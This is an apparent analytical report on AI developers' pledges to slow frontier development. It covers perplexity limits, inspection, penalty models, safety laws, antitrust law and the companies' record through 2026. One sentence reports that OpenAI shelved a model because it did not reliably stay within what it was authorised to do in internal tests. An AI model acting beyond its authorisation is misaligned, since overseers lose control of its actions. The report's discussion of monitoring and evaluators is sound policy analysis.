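Evaluators also need something definite to measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the negative of the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

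OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal, measured on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to around 0.76 for a model that began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

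A perplexity limit has an advantage over counting chips because developers can't get round it by training more efficiently. Better algorithms lower perplexity just as more computing power does. A developer can also track perplexity during a training run and stop before it crosses the limit.

But perplexity covers only pretraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces Pachocki's warning that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

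Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. For example, a model that scores 0.8 per token with tokens averaging four bytes predicts the text only as well as one that scores 1.0 with tokens averaging five bytes. The first has the better score per token, but both score 0.2 per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, therefore suggested that companies might have to report bits per byte. Microsoft could publish a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its own model only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text.

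A shared test and a score per byte would solve that problem, but a developer could still hide a violation by making its best model look worse than it is or by not disclosing the model. To rule out both, an outsider would have to run the test on the real model and know that no better one existed. An evaluator embedded in the company might manage to run the test, but knowing that there is no better model requires an account of the company's computing power.

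Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that he also left open what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it, though he gave a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors (tools that read a model's written reasoning) as an example. The proposal is therefore still incomplete as a pledge, but it names a quantity that a usable condition could include.

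Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural basis for limits and hoped that other companies would publish their scores. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do so, but thinks it may have to wait until 14 December, when securities law restrictions on its statements following its stock market listing end.

### Inspection and secrecy

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Arming is expensive, so rivals should gain by agreeing to do less of it. But each needs to see enough of the other's weapons programme to be sure that it is complying, and showing that much may make a state easier to attack or defeat. Where no level of inspection is both revealing enough and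 safe enough, the states keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three sets of cases, including the Cold War.

The prisoner's dilemma with detection can illustrate this obstacle. Mutual slowing is worth 9 points to a developer and mutual racing 7, so it will accept inspection only if the secrets it loses are worth no more than 2. Suppose each percentage point of detection exposes secrets worth 0.03 points. Inspection deters cheating once the chance of detection, *d*, reaches 33 per cent and remains acceptable up to 67 per cent, so an agreement is possible. If each percentage point exposes secrets worth 0.09 points instead, the developer will refuse anything above 22 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating.

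In AI, the most useful evidence may also be the most sensitive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, explaining that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Full disclosure could therefore have sped up the race that the inspection was meant to help control. States also worry that inspections would reveal where important data centres are and so make them easier to sabotage.

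One option is to let a third party see the secrets and publish only its conclusions. Anthropic gives this as its reason for using evaluators, and METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk freely, describe what had been redacted, and say which findings depended on it. But a rival still has to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's position inside both Anthropic and OpenAI might help, since a common evaluator could tell each company whether the other was keeping an agreement without revealing how either trains its models.

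Another reply is to choose promises that an inspector can check without learning much. The start date of a training run reveals little about the developer's methods. A perplexity score is more sensitive because it reveals how good the model is, but it doesn't reveal how the developer made it.

Hardware guarantees take this idea furthest, because a chip could confirm that it had followed a rule without disclosing anything else. But the device might also be used to spy. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they expect some states to insist on a completely new design for this reason. If two blocs didn't trust each other enough to share even a new design, each could supply its own processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might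 raise the overhead from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent, a small burden compared with a race. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted to protect the part that compares the outputs.

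## Penalties for breaking a pledge, and the antitrust obstacle

Where secrecy keeps inspection too weak to deter cheating, a penalty can make up the difference. In the detection model, a developer that races against a slowing rival gets 10 if nobody notices in time and 7 if the rival does. Suppose a developer that is caught also loses *F*. It then expects

10(1 − *d*) + (7 − *F*)*d* = 10 − *d*(3 + *F*)

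Keeping the agreement yields 9, so slowing is the best reply to a slowing rival if *d*(3 + *F*) is at least 1.

| Chance of detection (*d*) | Smallest penalty that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 17 |

A penalty does nothing to compensate a developer whose rival cheats anyway. If *d* is 0.2 and *F* is 2, a developer should slow down only if it is certain that its rival will. Raising *F* to 20 lowers that threshold belief to 61 per cent. (The rival faces the same penalty, which is a reason to expect it to comply.)

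False alarms make penalties less useful. If *d* is 0.2 and an honest developer has a one-in-ten chance of losing both the slowdown and the penalty *F*, then *F* has to be 6 instead of 2.

### Staff, customers and investors

A company's staff could impose part of *F* by leaving. Amodei describes how recruits spread responsible practices through rewards, and he adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Punishing a broken pledge would require people to resign or speak out, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September over the danger of AI. But Mowshowitz worries on thezvi that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. If so, companies could overestimate how much staff care about it.

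Customers have less reason to punish a company for racing, since they get a better product. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's argument that consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Fear of losing customers gives a company a reason to fix faults they can see, but not to keep a promise about its pace. A lawsuit in September objected to slowing down, alleging that four developers' public agreement to do so was an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers, according to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026).

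Investors can sue an American company over materially misleading statements. A pledge that the company never meant to keep might qualify, but shareholders would have to show that it was false when made, that it affected the share price and that this lost them money. A company that breaks a promise to slow down may well become more valuable, at least until something goes wrong, so its shareholders would have few losses to claim. Keeping the promise may be riskier. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a joint slowdown, lists directors' fiduciary duties and private lawsuits among the risks of taking part. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. That protects a decision to slow down but does not require one.

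### Laws that turn safety promises into duties

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that give some safety promises legal force.

| Rules | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
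| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Adopt a safety framework; proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable | None of its own, but it is a way to show compliance with the Act |

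None of these rules requires a developer to match a rival's pace. SB 53 would apply to a broken promise to slow down if the developer had put the promise in its published framework. It also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a pledge that was insincere from the start. A chief executive who sincerely promises restraint in an essay and later changes his mind probably breaks neither rule.

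The EU code comes closest to a duty to stop, but the duty depends on the model's risks, not on what competitors do. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, notes that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. These are the areas where pledges to slow down matter most. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that Europe had already put into law much of what Amodei asked for in September. This is truer of outside scrutiny of models than of limits on pace. Still, compliance is a legal obligation, according to European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said the Commission had sent its first requests for information (Ekonomist, *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*).

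The American fines are far too small to deter a company from racing. Suppose one point in the model is worth 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar company, or $10 billion. The penalty of 2, which deters cheating when *d* is 0.2, would then be $20 billion, 20,000 times California's maximum for one violation. An EU fine of 3 per cent on a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, or 0.15 points. It would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating only slightly, from 33 to 32 per cent.

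### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

A company can often avoid even these fines by rewriting its policy. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that regrets a promise to slow down can therefore delete the promise and start racing its rivals without formally breaching it.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, says that AI companies' "if-then commitments", which tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, are often relatively vague and explicitly preliminary. He defends them because he thinks companies will learn to manage risk faster by trying out imperfect rules and correcting them than by waiting for mature research. That is a good reason to let a company revise its tests and safeguards, but a pledge that a company can revise at any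 time offers little protection to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

A company can also keep its strongest promises out of the document that the law enforces. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so they bind the company even less.

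If a company can avoid a formal breach three times in four, a penalty of 8 deters it as much as a guaranteed penalty of 2. A notice period would help. The company could promise to publish any weaker version of its pledge six months before it takes effect, so that rivals could resume their own work before the company gained anything by leaving.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Rivals could write a larger penalty into a contract with one another, but antitrust law may forbid the contract. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can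 Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test this.

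The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is designed. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told and pause similar work. They all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of this scheme. The last column of the table follows Felstead's analysis.

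| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed anything |
| Pausing agreement | A commitment to the other developers | High, because a court may see a bare limit on output |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
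| Legal requirement | A statute | Largely gone, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The voluntary version is the safest legally but gives rivals the least assurance. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement. Almost anything that raises *d* or *F* between companies therefore also raises their legal risk.

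Section 1 doesn't stop a developer from slowing down alone, or a rival from noticing and independently doing the same. Exchanging unilateral steps, as Osgood proposed, is therefore legally safer than exchanging promises. A public conditional pledge is harder to classify. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an antitrust case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with analysts to tell its only competitor the terms on which Valassis would end a price war. The FTC objected to the offer itself, without alleging that the competitor had accepted, and Valassis settled. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. That statement has a similar form, although its purpose is very different.

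The September lawsuit, which The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) also describes, will test how courts treat such statements if it gets far enough. To win under Section 1, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed with one another rather than separately endorsing the same idea.

Lawyers disagree about how strong such a case would be. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions incidental to a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies' own statements had put them in a difficult position, and that they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly expects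 a court to treat companies more favourably if they fund safety research together but each set their own timetable. However, a rival would learn little from that kind of agreement about whether the others will slow down.

### What companies and authorities said in 2026

In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Some companies seem to have wanted more than this waiver. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

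Altman had also endorsed pacing, but OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Lehane may be right about talking, but an agreement on how fast to train models might need a waiver.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because having both could protect them from new competitors. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. The Justice Department was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, considered existing law sufficient but offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two enforcers from the previous administration, also saw no need for an exemption.

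Existing guidance doesn't settle whether antitrust law allows competing AI developers to agree on restraint. A 2014 joint statement by the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats, but it didn't cover release dates or the pace of development. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure even what they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models.

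As of mid-November, specialists were still debating whether the antitrust agencies should issue guidance on AI safety. Most respondents to a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would help, but it couldn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

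European law raises a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Huijts thinks it could apply to coordinated pacing that limited innovation or disadvantaged new companies. He believes that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful. The European Commission has already fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing to hold back technology that would have cut emissions more than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which limited a public benefit, an AI slowdown would aim to provide one. But *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) suggests that Europe's top enforcer sees competition as one way to reduce AI risk. Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have granted an exemption for pacing or published guidance on it.

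### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposed law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids the antitrust problem because it sets no limit on pace. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and puts a board committee in charge of the whole system.

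Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also has no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, and its rivals might never find out. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which could lead to discussions about the pace of AI development. If it did, the president's signature wouldn't protect them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that officials' tacit approval does not make a cartel lawful.

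Amodei proposed something much stronger in November. His law would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI gives the fullest account of its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, not only when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
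- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that models could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

The wait limits how often AI can improve AI, but not how much better each generation is. Even if each new model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, compared with 26 under the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted. A company might also avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to trigger it. The fifth principle could apply to such a company, but Amodei suggested no values for the thresholds.

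Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it would be effective, since a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the rules on risk reports without taking them seriously. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He thinks the plan gives regulators too much power without explaining who would control them, and would let the leading companies write rules that keep others out. Others consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

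### What a law changes, and the rivals it can't reach

A conditional pledge lapses if the rival races, so a penalty for breaking it falls only on a developer that races alone. A law can penalise racing whatever rivals do. In the detection model, a developer facing a racing rival would then expect 7 − *dF* from racing and 7*d* from slowing. Slowing is better even in that case if

*dF* ≥ 7(1 − *d*)

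The penalty *F* has to be at least 7 if the chance of detection is one in two, and at least 28 if it is one in five. Once the penalty is this large, slowing is the dominant action. A developer still has to believe that the regulator will catch and punish domestic rivals that break the pledge, but it no longer has to judge whether those rivals are sincere.

American law can't bind a developer in China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a law slowed American companies by three months a year and Chinese companies kept their pace, a nine-month lead would last three years. Amodei therefore wants to combine the law with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more comfortable than Amodei suggests. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if they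 had fewer new American models to learn from.

States that want a binding agreement have no equivalent of a domestic court. The International Court of Justice can rule on a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement by the UN Security Council. A state that catches its rival cheating can stop complying, but the model's payoff of 7 already includes that response. To penalize the rival further, the state would have to impose trade sanctions, withdraw from other agreements the rival values, or seize assets the rival had placed in escrow.

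These penalties are credible only if the state would impose them. Sanctions also hurt the country that applies them, and once the rival has cheated, a government may prefer to spend its effort on catching up. A country that already denies its rival advanced chips also can't use new chip export controls as a threat, though it could offer to relax the existing ones and restore them after a breach.

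A domestic law could make a state's pledge more believable, because foreign governments can read the law and would see if the legislature repealed it. The law would reassure them less if it exempted secret military projects.

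## What AI developers pledged and what they then did

No law yet obliges a developer to match a rival's pace, so rivals have to judge a pledge partly by what companies did after earlier ones. That record is easy to misread because a pledge is tested only when its trigger occurs or when keeping it becomes burdensome. Until then, a sincere developer and one that intends to race regardless behave alike. Both continue at full speed because their rivals do, and neither has broken its pledge.

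Keeping a promise that requires little sacrifice adds little evidence of sincerity. Suppose sincere developers keep 95 per cent of such promises and racers keep 80 per cent. A rival that starts at even odds and sees a developer keep one should be only 54 per cent sure that the developer is sincere. If the promise requires a large sacrifice, and sincere developers still keep 95 per cent but racers keep only 20 per cent, the rival should be 83 per cent sure.

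| Pledge | Date | Condition | Tested? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it | April 2018 | The project is safety-conscious and close to building AGI first | No | OpenAI still competes |
| OpenAI would give safety research 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured | July 2023 | None | Yes, by its cost | The team reportedly never got it |
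| Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind | September 2023 | None about rivals, except in an emergency | Yes, by its cost | Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 |
| Twenty companies would publish safety frameworks | May 2024 and later | None | Yes, but cheap to keep | Twelve published one |
| Demis Hassabis would support a pause | January 2026 | Every other company and country pauses | No | No general pause |
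| Anthropic would delay development | February 2026 | It has a significant lead and the risk is serious | Unclear | It delayed one training run |
| Anthropic expects to slow or pause | June 2026 | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | No | No such agreement |
| Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators | September 2026 | None | Yes | METR began work in October |
| OpenAI would do likewise | September 2026 | None | Yes | Narrower pilots in November |
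| OpenAI would never build superintelligence at the price of human control | November 2026 | None | No | Too recent to judge |

The two pledges that depend on rivals slowing down, one from Hassabis and one from Anthropic in June, have never had their conditions met, so nobody knows how often AI developers keep such pledges. The other cases are only indirect evidence.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

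OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory without a major product. It feared that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

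This goes further than a pledge to slow down if a rival does, because the developer that is behind stops racing altogether. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with little enmity could accept that, but a team at full enmity would keep racing.

OpenAI has never announced that the pledge's trigger has occurred, and the wording lets OpenAI decide whether it has. OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was both value-aligned and ahead. If it thinks it is level with its competitors, it does not have to act, however close to AGI they all are.

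The promise would also be far harder to keep now than in 2018. OpenAI has been preparing a stock market listing at more than a trillion dollars, and its investors are unlikely to welcome handing its work to Anthropic. The clause also fits poorly with what the company now says about competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A single project that absorbs its former rivals would concentrate power. Anthropic would be unwise to plan on OpenAI keeping the promise.

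### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and set out the safeguards each level required. The company said this would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it became able to scale them up before it could follow the safety procedures. This commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly.

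The policy was tested in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model needed the third level's safeguards, so it applied them. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. The narrower standard may have been reasonable, and Anthropic did add real protections. But the episode showed rivals that a requirement could change just before it became binding.

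Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. In its place, Anthropic adopted four main measures:

- It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.
- It began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. The company grades its own progress and doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments.
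- It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.
- It would delay development if it judged that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was also significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change in Billy Perrigo's TIME article *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), saying that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had made little progress on safety, and that one company could not reach the highest security levels without outside help.

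Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Competition is a weak excuse for breaking this promise, because rivals were already racing when Anthropic made it in 2023. The company had either misjudged how much it would lose through restraint or become unwilling to accept that loss.

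The new promise to delay applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is when it has the least reason to race because it will probably win anyway. The promise lapses once a rival comes close, which is when that rival most needs reassurance. A promise to pause if other leading developers paused would have addressed Kaplan's worry too, and those developers could have triggered it by pausing themselves.

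In November, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models because it decided that they needed better alignment and security "than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This was roughly what its old promise would have required, but Anthropic had already dropped that promise, so rivals could not have counted on the pause in advance.

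### Offers to pause if everyone else does

The plainest offer by the head of a frontier laboratory came in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis at Davos whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said "I think so" and described his long-standing hope that the world's scientists would take the final steps towards AGI together. He was answering a hypothetical question and didn't commit Google to anything. His condition would also be extremely hard to meet, since any one government or start-up could prevent the pause by refusing to join. An insincere chief executive could therefore have given the same answer at almost no risk.

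Anthropic set a slightly easier condition in June. It wanted "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that Anthropic wanted rules on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. The company argued that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

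This offer at least specifies the kind of rival that matters and requires verification. But Anthropic wrote "multiple" instead of giving a number, and did not say which companies or countries had to take part. It pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the offer was "a genuine call to slow down", because Amodei's essays had persuaded him that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

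OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that decisions about pace should not be left to any one laboratory or company and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A developer that defers to governments in this way makes no promise to its rivals about what it will do before a government acts.

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which made Anthropic's offer harder to interpret. One reason he gave was the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. A pause that included those states would remove that danger, but his other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and presumes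 he would still say no.

Whether Amodei would regret even a universal pause matters to a rival deciding whether to meet Anthropic's condition. If he would, a promise to join one isn't self-committing. He could still sincerely want everyone to slow down, since a slower pace keeps most of the benefits he describes.

### From the staff letter to the September essay

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on thezvi. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

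Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, but Musk's company was notably absent. A count on 28 July found 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 per cent of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9 per cent).

The letter bound nobody, and the signatories' bosses were free to ignore it, but rivals may have learned more from it than they would from a chief executive's statement. A company gains customers and a better chance of winning when its rivals slow down, while an individual researcher gains much less, apart from any shares, and so has less reason to feign concern. Each company could see from the letter that hundreds of people at its competitors wanted the option of slowing down.

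Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies. Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

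Of the three, only Altman matched Amodei's concrete commitment to admit embedded evaluators. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction without saying what their companies would do. Altman also said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a public offering doesn't slow research, though it spares a company some pressure from shareholders. Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

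Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join them. Three days later, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His answer was the most informative of the four for a rival that would slow down only if all the leading developers did, because it made that condition much less likely to be met.

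On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, by then a former White House official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

### What the companies did over the next eleven weeks

The developers kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and followed it with another release in November. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which it called its new frontier model, though it restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

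OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). By 18 November, OpenAI had listed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, according to a headline on overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The public therefore waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model.

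Releases are weak evidence of the current pace of training, because a company may have trained a model months before releasing it. OpenAI's perplexity scores are more useful. Mowshowitz infers from them that pretraining improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and that by 22 November OpenAI had an internal base model better than any it had released. The scores don't show when OpenAI trained that model or whether it would have had a better one without its September pause.

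Only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work, and they did so at different times. OpenAI's pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, and the run that Anthropic postponed was not due to start until November. Neither company described its step as a response to the other's. Both could claim to have passed Sacks's test, since they acted without waiting for a law, but neither step was the reciprocal action that a conditional pledge promises.

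The commitments to embed evaluators are the closest thing to reciprocity in the 2026 record. One company made a commitment, a rival matched it within hours, and both then took steps to carry it out. OpenAI's version gives evaluators narrower access than Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully delivered. Embedding evaluators was also much less demanding than slowing down would be. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, under which a company can use outside auditors without embedding anyone.

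### The November proposals

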